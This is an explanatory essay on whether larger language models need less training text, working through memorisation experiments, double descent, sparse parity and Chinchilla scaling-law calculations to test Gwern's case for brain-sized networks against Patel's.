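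In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) controlled how many times each model saw a passage. They trained three models on 83 billion tokens, mostly from the web, and mixed in long passages from old books. Some passages appeared once and others up to 128 times, with 500 passages at each frequency. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked how far it could continue without a mistake. The table shows the longest perfect continuation, with the number of passages that reached it in brackets. The longest continuation they tested was 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words.

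| Times the passage appeared | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

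The smallest model needed 64 exposures before it could continue at least one passage perfectly for 5,000 tokens, the middle one needed 32, and the largest needed 16. The largest model, eight times the size of the smallest, therefore needed a quarter as many exposures, though each figure depends on only one or two passages.

Recall of these memories fell sharply when the prompt started a little way into the passage, and the largest model lost its advantage over the middle-sized one.

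Memorising is also the kind of learning people are worst at. If the trend in these three models continued, a network with 100 trillion parameters would remember a page after reading it once, which people can't do with their 100 trillion synapses. Either the brain doesn't learn like an enlarged language model, or something in it strongly discourages memorising. Gwern's proposal relies on the second possibility, in the form of strong regularisation.

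### Depth and width

Kaplan and colleagues found that among networks with the same number of parameters, shape made little difference over a wide range. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. A 3% difference still matters, because by their formula it takes about 50% more parameters to reduce the loss by that much. Networks with only one layer did clearly worse than the general trend.

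In a more recent comparison of several network shapes, somewhat deeper networks did better on practical tests than shallower ones with the same number of parameters (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*). The Chinese video company Bilibili ran the comparison before training a model with 1.9 billion parameters on 2.8 trillion tokens, and chose 36 layers based on the results.

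Gwern's proposal calls for a deep and narrow network. The experiment with the greatest range of sizes, in *Tensor Programs V*, made a network wider but kept it at four layers, so it didn't test whether a very deep network would learn as reliably.

### A fresh stream and a fixed stock

A network that learns faster from a stream of new text does not necessarily learn more from a limited amount. Suppose a large network reaches some level of performance after a billion tokens of new text, and a small one needs five billion. If only a billion tokens exist, the small network can go through them five times. Networks learn less from repeated text than from new text, but they still learn something, so the small network might partly catch up.

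A child is closer to the second situation. If a person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, the relevant measure is the most a learner could learn from those words, including by going over them again.

Kaplan and colleagues' hundredfold figure counts every token a network processed, including repeats. A training run of the usual length processed about 131 billion tokens, so it went through the 23 billion available nearly six times. The slowest-learning networks were therefore trained partly on repeated text, and the saving in distinct text would be less than a hundredfold.

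When the same researchers trained networks on a small, fixed amount of text, extra size stopped helping. The larger networks began to overfit, fitting the details of the training text at the expense of predicting new text. To avoid this, a network eight times as large needed about five times as much text. So a larger network can match a smaller one with less text, but it needs more text to benefit fully from its size.

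That limit may be partly due to how they trained the networks. They used the same mild regularisation throughout and warned that improving it could change the results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that, with better regularisation, training on 200 million tokens can match the standard method on about 460 million, or about a billion if one also combines several networks.

Reinforcement learning shows the same contrast. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports large gains from making networks much deeper when agents could collect new experience. When agents had to learn from a fixed set of recordings, the four-layer network often did best.

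## Why would a larger network need fewer examples?

A small example shows why traditional statistics would expect a larger network to need more data.

Suppose the true rule is that y equals x. Someone measures y at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each measurement is off by half a unit, alternately too high and too low. The five values are 0.5, 0.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 4.5. A straight line has two parameters, and the best-fitting line predicts 5.1 at x = 5, where the right answer is 5. A curve with five parameters can pass through every point, but it predicts 20.5 at x = 5 because its extra parameters fit the measurement errors. Many more measurements would average those errors out, so the larger model needs more data to do as well as the line.

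### Past the point of overfitting

Five parameters are just enough to fit five points, which is the worst case because only one curve fits, however widely it swings between the points. With a hundred parameters, infinitely many curves fit, and the result depends on which one the training method finds. Standard methods tend to find one with small parameter values, which often swings much less.

As a model grows, its error on new examples can therefore fall, rise to a peak and fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes where the model can just barely fit its training data, as *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains. The name is recent, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to work done some three decades before the name, and shows it in both a simple linear model and an image-recognition network. Beyond the peak, larger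 models fit the training data about equally well but can be easier to compress, which suggests that their solutions are simpler.

The peak is easiest to see when the data contain many mistakes. A demonstration in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) uses photographs, 15% of which were deliberately mislabelled. In practice, regularisation and stopping training early mostly remove the peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), this may be why the peak generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models improve with size.

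Larger networks also reach a lower loss when text is scarce, if the regularisation is tuned. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, a network with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.88. Much stronger weight decay reduced this to 3.42, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters then reached 3.35, even though it had 14 parameters for every token.

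A parameter count also overstates how much a network can memorise. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024, *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*) trained networks on larger and larger sets of images until the networks could no longer get every label right. With random labels, which can only be memorised, the networks could label far fewer images correctly than they had parameters.

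These results remove the main reason to expect large networks to do worse with little data. They don't explain why large networks would do better, but researchers have proposed several mechanisms.

### A better chance of a lucky start

A network begins training with random parameter values, and some of its neurons may happen to start close to something useful. This is more likely in a wider network because it has more neurons.

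*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a puzzle called sparse parity. A light bulb is wired to a row of switches, but only a few of them affect it, and flipping any one of those always turns the bulb on or off. The learner sees whether the bulb is on for random settings of the switches, and has to work out which switches matter.

Here is a case with five switches, where 1 means on and 0 means off. The learner knows that two switches matter.

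| Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Switch 4 | Switch 5 | Bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | off |

The answer is switches 2 and 4, and the bulb is on when exactly one of them is on. Each of the other nine pairs conflicts with at least one row, so four examples are enough for someone who checks all ten pairs.

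Backpropagation makes small adjustments to each connection instead of checking every pair of switches. Looking at switches one at a time doesn't help, because over many examples the bulb is on half the time whether switch 2 is on or off. The only guidance is a faint statistical difference between relevant and irrelevant switches, and that difference depends on the neuron's other connections. A neuron connected to many switches needs a great many examples to detect it.

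Suppose four of 50 switches matter, and each neuron starts with strong connections to only ten switches chosen at random. About one neuron in 1,100 will be strongly connected to all four that matter. That neuron has to learn which four of ten switches matter instead of which four of 50, which takes roughly 125 times fewer examples by Edelman and colleagues' formula. A network of ten neurons almost certainly won't contain such a neuron, while a network of 10,000 will have about nine.

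The researchers proved that widening a two-layer network can reduce the number of examples it needs in this way. They then trained about 200,000 networks, each with 10 to 100,000 neurons, on 100 to a million examples, using both sparse and ordinary random initial weights. Wider networks succeeded with smaller datasets and needed fewer training steps, and extra width never hurt.

They found similar benefits on 16 tables of real data, especially when they trained on only a small part of each table. The tests on real data matter because parity is an unusually hard puzzle. Most real problems offer partial clues, so a network can improve gradually without a lucky neuron.

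A wide network may be necessary only to find the solution. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes a solution that is compact once learned but takes a much richer network to discover. This fits with Gwern's expectation that engineers could prune his giant network after training.

The saving has limits. Edelman and colleagues proved that if the training steps contain some noise, the number of parameters, steps and examples, multiplied together, must be at least roughly equal to the number of possible combinations of switches. A network at that limit can learn from a tenth of the data only if it is at least ten times larger or trains for at least ten times as long. However wide the network is, it also needs enough examples to identify the right combination. With four important switches among 50, there are 230,300 combinations, and it takes about 18 on-or-off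 observations to tell them apart.

The benefit from this mechanism therefore levels off once the network is wide enough to contain the lucky neurons it needs, and that width depends on the problem. If only four of 1,000 inputs matter, there are 41 billion possible sets of four, so even a network as large as the brain could still benefit from being wider when learning such a pattern. Nobody knows how much of what a child learns involves patterns this hard to find.

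### Less random variation

Two networks that start from different random values will make somewhat different predictions, even if they train on the same examples. Part of each network's error therefore comes from its starting values. Averaging the predictions of many networks cancels much of this error, and a wide network behaves partly like such an average.

Golubeva and colleagues cite work showing that a large ensemble (a group of networks whose predictions are averaged) trains much like a single wide network. They also tried to explain why widening a network helped even when they didn't add parameters. In a simplified model, the wide, sparse networks that did best were the ones that behaved most like an infinitely wide network at the start of training.

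Depth may help in a similar way. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that the layers of a language model reduce error mainly by averaging, so part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers. Another part is inversely proportional to width, because the model has to represent many more features than it has room for, and they interfere with each other.

Gains of this kind level off quickly. If random variation adds 0.10 to a network's loss and that part shrinks in inverse proportion to width, making the network ten times wider cuts it to 0.01. Further widening can remove only the remaining 0.01. If misleading or incomplete examples lead every network to make the same mistake, widening can't correct it.

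Current language models may still be some way from this floor. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that calculations for infinitely wide networks describe real ones well on simple photographs, but overestimate their performance when there is a lot of data relative to the size of the model. The brain has little data relative to its size, with far more synapses than words heard. If this mechanism works in the brain at all, it probably already provides nearly all the benefit it can.

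### Faster progress on weak patterns

A network learns the strong patterns in data almost at once, but weak ones take much longer because each example moves the parameters only slightly in the right direction. If a larger network can safely take bigger steps, it will learn the weak patterns from fewer examples.

Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling*, worked out when a larger network needs fewer examples, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The network has a fixed set of random features, and training adjusts only how much each one counts. The strength of the patterns in the data falls off as a power law. For a set of small photographs, the researchers measured an exponent of about 1.8, so with ordinary training the hundredth strongest pattern takes about 4,000 times as long to learn as the strongest.

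A network with too few features can't represent part of the right answer. The resulting error never goes away and keeps disturbing the parameters, which limits how fast the network can learn. Adding features reduces the disturbance. For some kinds of data, doubling the width more than doubles the effective learning rate, so the wider network needs fewer steps and no more computation in total. Each step in the model uses new examples, so the wider network also needs fewer examples.

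The benefit of extra width shrinks once the network has enough features to represent the whole answer. After that, the effective learning rate grows at most with the square root of the width, and in some conditions it hardly changes. Lavie and colleagues note that part of the wide network's advantage comes from the narrow one running out of capacity before it reaches the target.

They trained networks with between 1,120 and 4.1 million features to distinguish animals from objects in real photographs. As the theory predicted for data of this kind, the narrower networks used less computation than the wider ones to reach a given loss, as long as they had enough capacity to reach it.

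So this mechanism also predicts that the reduction in examples needed levels off, at a network size that depends on the data. That size is hard to predict for language because the theory leaves out the way a real language model's features change during training.

### Room for rarer skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. It suggests that predicting text requires a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network either has or doesn't. Some quanta are useful in almost every sentence and others hardly ever, and networks learn the most useful ones first.

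Two things can limit how far down the list a network gets:

- **Size.** If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a network with ten times as many parameters has room for ten times as many quanta.
- **Data.** If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a quantum, it can learn only those that come up often enough in its training data.

Suppose the quanta's frequency of use follows a power law, falling steadily from the most common to the rarest. The loss then falls smoothly as the network or its training data grows, even though the network gains each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues confirmed this with 500 versions of the switch puzzle, some much more common than others. Larger networks solved more versions, roughly in order from most to least common.

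"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also examines language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens, the loss dropped abruptly at a particular size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one skill. On most tokens, it fell at several sizes, which could mean that predicting them takes several skills. If the theory explains how the loss fell with size, learning ten times as many skills would take ten times as many parameters and about 12 times as much data.

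*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

The larger problem for the argument from brain size is that, in the simplest version of this picture, extra parameters don't reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a skill takes 100 examples to learn and comes up once in ten million tokens. A person who encounters 200 million words by adulthood would meet it about 27 times. A network trained on those words wouldn't learn the skill, however large it was, and its extra parameters would go unused.

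In practice, the limits set by network size and by data probably interact, so a larger network can make up for some missing data. Xu and colleagues use a formula that allows for this, but even in their formula, the loss of an infinitely large network depends only on how much text it was trained on.

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) finds a similar limit with a different method. It calculates what the best possible learner could learn from a given number of examples when the data come from a simple network with strong and weak features. The features become learnable one at a time as the number of examples grows, and a feature half as strong as another needs roughly four times as many. If there are too few examples to learn a feature, making the learner wider does not help.

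Size could still reduce the number of examples a network needs to learn each skill. *Why Larger Models Learn More* gives evidence for one way this might happen. A small network learns a little from an example of a rare task, but training on common tasks soon overwrites what it learned, so it has to start again at the next example. A larger network has spare parameters, so it can build on what it learned before.

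Researchers added two invented tasks to the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One was to compare pairs of tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them, and these models also gave correct answers for pairs they hadn't seen in training. In a model with 20 million parameters, training on ordinary text often changed the parameters involved in the comparison task in ways that affected it. In a model with a billion parameters, this interference almost disappeared.

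The paper treats this as a separate advantage from sample efficiency, but a network that doesn't have to relearn things should also need fewer examples. For any one skill, the advantage ends once interference is close to zero, which happened at around a billion parameters for the comparison task. Even rarer skills could benefit from larger networks, if they appear in the data often enough to be learned. A child's worth of text has far fewer such skills than the whole internet, so making the network larger will stop helping much sooner.

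### Smooth fits take many more parameters

Gwern's case for enormous networks also draws on a 2021 theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke about how smoothly a model can fit its data. In a smooth fit, a small change to the input makes only a small change to the output. Image classifiers often lack this property, so an invisible change to a photograph may cause one to mistake a panda for a gibbon.

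Fitting some number of examples takes roughly that many parameters. The theorem says that fitting them smoothly takes about that many multiplied by the number of dimensions of the input. The formula, as *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives it, is that the steepness of the fit must be at least about

ε × √(nd/p)

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, p is the number of parameters and ε measures how far below the noise level the model's error falls. Making the model 100 times larger lowers the minimum steepness by a factor of ten.

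MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Hinton used, has 60,000 images with 784 pixels each. By this formula, fitting them smoothly would take about 47 million parameters, compared with 60,000 to fit them at all. The true number for a smooth fit is probably lower, since images of digits don't vary in 784 independent ways. Hinton's network had half a billion parameters, well above both figures.

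The proof requires the data to be spread out in a certain regular way and the labels to contain noise. Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the requirement on how the data are spread, *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension to the error measures that classifiers commonly use, and *Four Extensions* covers some data in which each example depends on the one before. None of these papers gives the number of dimensions in a passage of text, which is needed to calculate a size for a language model.

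In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern extrapolates anyway. He starts with a rough estimate, from the researchers who proved the theorem, that models for a dataset like ImageNet are at least a hundred times too small. He then guesses that a model like GPT-3 "might need to be, say, 100 trillion parameters". He reaches the same figure from grokking experiments, and the two estimates are equally rough.

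The theorem gives the minimum size a network needs to fit its data smoothly. It doesn't show that training will find such a fit, or that a larger network will need fewer examples. The minimum size is also proportional to the amount of data. GPT-3 had about 500 billion tokens available, while Gwern wants to train on about 130 million. If GPT-3 needed 100 trillion parameters to fit its data smoothly, the same formula would give only about 26 billion for Gwern's data.

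The other problem is that the theorem applies only to models that fit their training data more closely than the noise should allow, which means they have memorised some of it. Gwern wants a network that memorises very little, so if the training worked as he hopes, the theorem might not apply to it.

The theorem therefore doesn't predict a data saving at any network size, including the brain's. Gwern asks how large a network can get before extra parameters stop saving data, and whether better regularisation could raise that limit. He doesn't know the answer, and wonders why nobody has found it.

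## How much data could unlimited size save, according to scaling laws?

According to the best-known scaling law for language models, a network of unlimited size would need about a seventh as much text as a well-proportioned network to reach the same loss. The saving can exceed a hundredfold when the comparison is with a small network trained on an enormous amount of text. These figures come from a fitted formula, and nobody has trained a network large enough to check them.

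### The formula

The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens read in training.
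- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text. It isn't zero, because nobody can predict every word of a text.
- A/N<sup>a</sup> is the extra loss from having too few parameters. The rest of this section calls it the size term.
- B/D<sup>b</sup> is the extra loss from having read too little text, or the data term.
- A and B set how large the two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink.

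Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, took about the same computation to train but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, so Gopher's four times as many parameters didn't make up for having about a fifth as much training data.

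The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original results from the position and colour of the dots on a graph, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Most of the poor fit came from rounding the exponents. The rest came from the fitting program, which had stopped before it found the best values, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed.

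| Fit | E | A | a | B | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The correction also removed a contradiction. The original fit implied that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, the ratio their other two methods supported. The corrected fit gives about 20.

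### Deriving the limit

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. For each token, every parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction and four more to work out the correction. So an engineer can make a network 1% larger and train it on 1% less text with about the same amount of computation.

That swap shrinks the size term by about a% and raises the data term by about b%. If the loss falls overall, the network was too small for its text, and if the loss rises, it was already large enough. A network is compute-optimal, meaning that it has the lowest loss possible for the computation spent, when the two changes cancel:

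a × A/N<sup>a</sup> = b × B/D<sup>b</sup>

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same balance with calculus. At that balance, the size term is b/a times the data term. With the corrected constants, this ratio is 1.05, so limited size and limited text each cause about half of the avoidable loss.

Now let the network grow without limit. The size term disappears. To keep the loss where it was, the data term can grow to fill the space, which makes it 1 + b/a times as large as before, or 2.05 times. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D<sup>b</sup>, the amount of text can then fall by a factor of

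(1 + b/a)<sup>1/b</sup>

With the corrected constants, the limit is 2.05<sup>1/0.3658</sup>, or 7.1. The published constants give 8.5. Patel rounds this limit to a factor of about ten.

The limit doesn't depend on E, A or B, or on the size of the compute-optimal network. It is low because the network's limited size causes only half of the loss above E. The other half comes from limited text, and enlarging the network doesn't reduce it.

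Most of the saving comes from the first tenfold increase in size. A network 10 times larger than the compute-optimal one needs 3.5 times less text, one 100 times larger needs 5.3 times less, and one 1,000 times larger needs 6.3 times less. Even with less text, the largest would take about 160 times as much computation to train as the compute-optimal network, which helps explain why companies haven't tried it.

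### Some worked examples

The savings below are calculations from the formula, not results that either team published. They use the corrected constants except where stated.

A network with 100 trillion parameters would have one for each synapse in the brain. If it were trained on 200 million tokens, it would see about 150 million words, which is between the BabyLM figure for a twelve-year-old and Patel's figure for an adult. The size term would be 0.007 and the data term 1.917. Adding E gives a loss of 3.74.

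A compute-optimal network would reach the same loss with 54 million parameters and 1.4 billion tokens. It would be about the size of the smallest networks in the original experiments. The brain-sized network has almost two million times as many parameters and needs a seventh as much text. Making it even larger would lower its loss by less than 0.01.

A loss of 3.74 means that the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 42. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, the formula gives a loss of 1.89, or about 1 in 7. Llama's measured loss would differ somewhat, because Meta used other text and split it into tokens differently. According to the formula, even a network of unlimited size would need 1.4 trillion tokens to reach 1.89, almost 7,000 times as many as in the example.

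Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so unlimited size would have reduced the data needed by a factor of 11. This is more than the usual 7 because Llama was trained on 37 tokens per parameter, about twice the compute-optimal amount for a network of its size. With the published constants, the saving is only a factor of 4.8. Under those constants, the compute-optimal amount of text for so large a network is far higher, which would mean Llama had too little text for its size.

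The smallest Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens too. By the scaling law, a model of unlimited size could reach the same loss with 166 times less data. The table also includes Gopher, which was trained on too little data for its size.

| Network | Parameters | Tokens read | Tokens per parameter | Data saving from unlimited size, published constants | Data saving, corrected constants |
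|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Any compute-optimal network | varies | varies | varies | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, largest | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 | 4.8 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, smallest | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 55 | 166 |

Small networks trained on a lot of text have more to gain from size because additional text barely improves them. The 8-billion-parameter model's limited size accounts for about 85% of its avoidable loss. A compute-optimal network could match it with 34 billion parameters and about 640 billion tokens. Making the network about four times larger therefore cuts the text it needs by a factor of 23, and growing it from there to unlimited size cuts the text by the usual further factor of 7.

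The factor of 23 comes only from reversing a choice that Meta made deliberately. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal because small models are cheap to run afterwards. A company that expects millions of users can save money overall by spending more on training.

This saving depends on the choice of baseline, as did the almost hundredfold saving that Kaplan and colleagues reported. The baseline also matters when comparing models with people, because a larger model could have learned as much as a small one from far less text.

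### Other fits and other formulas

Kaplan and colleagues had fitted formulas of a different shape two years earlier. One applies to a fixed stock of text, where training stops as soon as the loss on new text stops falling:

L = [(N<sub>c</sub>/N)<sup>0.74</sup> + D<sub>c</sub>/D]<sup>0.103</sup>

N<sub>c</sub> and D<sub>c</sub> are constants. Two networks have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so the derivation above also applies here, with a = 0.74 and b = 1. Unlimited size would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 2.4.

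Their formula for a network learning from a fresh stream of text gives a limit of 23. But they warn against trusting it for very large networks, because it doesn't describe the earliest part of training, and a huge network would reach the target loss early.

The limit of 2.4 probably isn't reliable either, although it might seem more relevant because a person has a fixed stock of language. Those runs used mild regularisation, and the formula fitted poorly when the stock was only about 20 million tokens.

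More recent fits are mostly in the same range. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the Chinchilla formula to a large collection of web text with a equal to b, which simplifies the limit to 2<sup>1/b</sup>. An exponent of 0.35 would make that about 7. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to two newer sets of training runs and got exponents that give limits of 8 and 14. They also propose a formula in which size and text interact, because the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors when one of the two is scarce. Their formula was more accurate on both sets, but it gives lower limits of about 8 and 3.

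All these formulas become less trustworthy far from the data used to fit them. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse the further the predicted run is from the runs used to fit the formula. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative constants that fit each of four published sets of runs at least as well as the constants chosen by the standard method. When they extrapolated to 300 times the computation of the largest run, equally good fits gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

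The limit on the data saving is less sensitive than that, because it depends only on the two exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of each at about 0.02. Moving either exponent by two standard errors puts the limit between 6 and 8.5. Work by Mlodozeniec and Frei suggests that the real uncertainty is larger, but the error in the exponents would have to be enormous for the limit to be a thousand.

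### Is that enough to explain the human advantage?

Suppose a leading model has 5 trillion parameters and was trained on 100 trillion tokens, in line with Patel's estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Increasing it to 100 trillion parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of 4.7, and unlimited size would cut it by a factor of 8.3. These figures are rough, partly because many leading models use only some of their parameters on each token, while Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that use all of them.

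If the human advantage is between a thousandfold and a millionfold, a sevenfold saving would leave a factor of 140 to 140,000 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, size would account for 14% to 28% of the difference. Even the 166-fold saving for the smallest Llama would leave a factor of 6 to 6,000. People also learn far more from their 200 million words than that model's loss would suggest.

Patel says different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and he seems to be right. If the exponents for model size and data were equal, they would have to be about 0.1 for unlimited size to reduce the data needed a thousandfold. Ten times as much text would then reduce the data term by only 21%, compared with 57% in the corrected fit. The lowest data exponent in any of the Chinchilla-type fits above is 0.24.

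### Gwern's reply

Gwern rejects using the law this way. Hoffmann and colleagues studied how best to use a fixed amount of computing, not how to learn the most from limited text. They trained one kind of network on ordinary text with mostly standard settings, and their models mostly saw each passage only once. Gwern argues that the law therefore shows the least that this training method can do, and is little guide to networks trained differently. He compares calling human-like efficiency impossible on these grounds to judging modern language models by how the designs they replaced scaled.

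Changing one training setting has shifted the estimated trade-off between size and text before. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that an engineer with ten times as much computation should make the network 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a little over three times each. One reason for the difference was that Kaplan and colleagues had lowered the learning rate on the same schedule in every run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to.

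Gwern also points to a footnote in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper. They compared the training method Adam with AdamW, a version that handles weight decay differently. The model trained with AdamW was behind for about the first 80% of training but finished ahead. Gwern says this helped lead him to his proposal, because researchers could easily miss a better method if its advantage appears only near the end.

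A better training method could save more data than size does. Suppose a new method raised the data exponent from 0.3658 to 0.5 and left B unchanged. The data term would then fall to 0.15 after 200 million tokens instead of about 220 billion, a saving of more than a thousandfold. There is no particular reason to think B would stay the same, but the example shows how much depends on the exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that future training methods should try to raise both exponents.

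This does little to support the argument from brain size, however. If both exponents rose to 0.5, small networks would benefit too, and the most data that unlimited size could save would fall from a factor of 7 to a factor of 4. Most of the improvement would come from the learning method. Size would play a large role only if the new method worked only, or much better, in very large networks. Gwern believes it would, but the scaling laws are no evidence for this because the training runs behind them didn't use such a method.

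So Gwern's reply rebuts the claim that no artificial network could learn from as little text as a person. But Patel claims only that scaling up current models can't make up the difference, and Gwern more or less agrees, since he expects a giant network with the usual settings to overfit. The scaling law counts heavily against the strong version of the argument from size, in which a brain-sized network trained by present methods learns like a child, but hardly at all against Gwern's version.

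His reply also leaves open how much more data a different training recipe would save. He mentions gains of about tenfold from repeating text, using stronger weight decay and combining several networks. Multiplying a tenfold gain by the sevenfold gain from size is optimistic, because the two probably overlap, but even that would give a total of only 70-fold, well short of a thousandfold.

The formula could also overstate how well large networks perform. Besiroglu and colleagues left out the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter because the formula couldn't fit them. Some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than others that used similar computation. All five had less than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the brain-sized network in the example has far fewer, at 0.000002.

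A separate objection is that the law predicts how much data is saved at equal loss, but Patel compares that saving with a human advantage in competence. Gwern suspects that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predicts the next token better than people do. If so, people's competence doesn't come from a low loss, and a network might not need to reach Llama's loss to understand language as well as a child.

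But the sevenfold limit is the same at every level of loss, so this objection matters only if large networks are more competent than small ones with the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing a large network partway through training with smaller networks that had finished. Networks with the same loss on text like their training data did about equally well on books, Wikipedia and other kinds of text, whatever their size. The largest of those networks had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the test measured only prediction, so it doesn't rule out an advantage in reasoning or at much larger sizes.

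## What happens when very large networks are trained on very little text?

The Chinchilla law describes networks that mostly trained on each passage once and always had more text available. A person has perhaps 200 million words to learn from and half a million synapses for each word. Since 2025, several teams have partly recreated this situation by training networks on a small, fixed amount of text with as much computation as they could use.

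In these experiments, larger networks learn more from the same text, as long as something stops them from memorising it. But increasing their size soon stops helping, and most of the data saving comes from better training methods and averaging several networks.

### Learning from 200 million tokens

*Pre-training under infinite compute* describes the most direct test. A team at Stanford trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach.

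The team began with the usual settings. A network with 300 million parameters improved over several epochs, or passes through the text, and then got worse at predicting new text. Making the network larger hardly helped. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, even when the team chose the best number of epochs for each size, and a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

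The main problem was weak weight decay. Developers often use a value of 0.1, which goes back to GPT-3, but the two largest networks did best at 3.2, about 30 times higher. The team then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each size. Now the loss fell steadily from 150 million parameters to 1.4 billion, following

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N<sup>1.02</sup>

where N is in billions. The largest network had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the compute-optimal proportion. So when Kaplan and colleagues found that extra size stopped helping on a fixed stock of text, their mild regularisation was probably much of the reason.

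According to the formula, which has an exponent of about 1, doubling the network's size halves the gap between its loss and 3.43. The network with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of that limit. One with 100 trillion parameters would close almost all of the remaining gap, so increasing its size further would barely reduce the loss.

Regularisation helped at least as much as size did. With tuned settings, a network of only 300 million parameters reached a loss of 3.57, 0.18 lower than the best result from the usual settings. Growing the network without limit would lower the loss by a further 0.14.

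### Three small networks beat one unlimited one

The same team also trained ensembles, giving each network the same text but different starting values and a different order of examples.

Three networks with 300 million parameters each, 900 million in total, did better than 3.43, the projected limit for a single network of any size. By the formula above, a single network with 900 million parameters would reach only 3.49.

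This is a problem for an argument based on the number of synapses, because how the parameters were divided among networks mattered more than how many there were. A large network behaves partly like an ensemble, since averaging cancels random variation in both, but here the real ensemble did something the large network didn't. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, the team suggests that text contains several clues to the same answer, and that one network tends to learn some of them while separately trained networks learn others.

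In principle the brain could work this way too. It has enough synapses for about 70,000 networks of 1.4 billion connections each. If groups of neurons learn separately and then combine their outputs, having many synapses would help, but only because of how the brain organises them.

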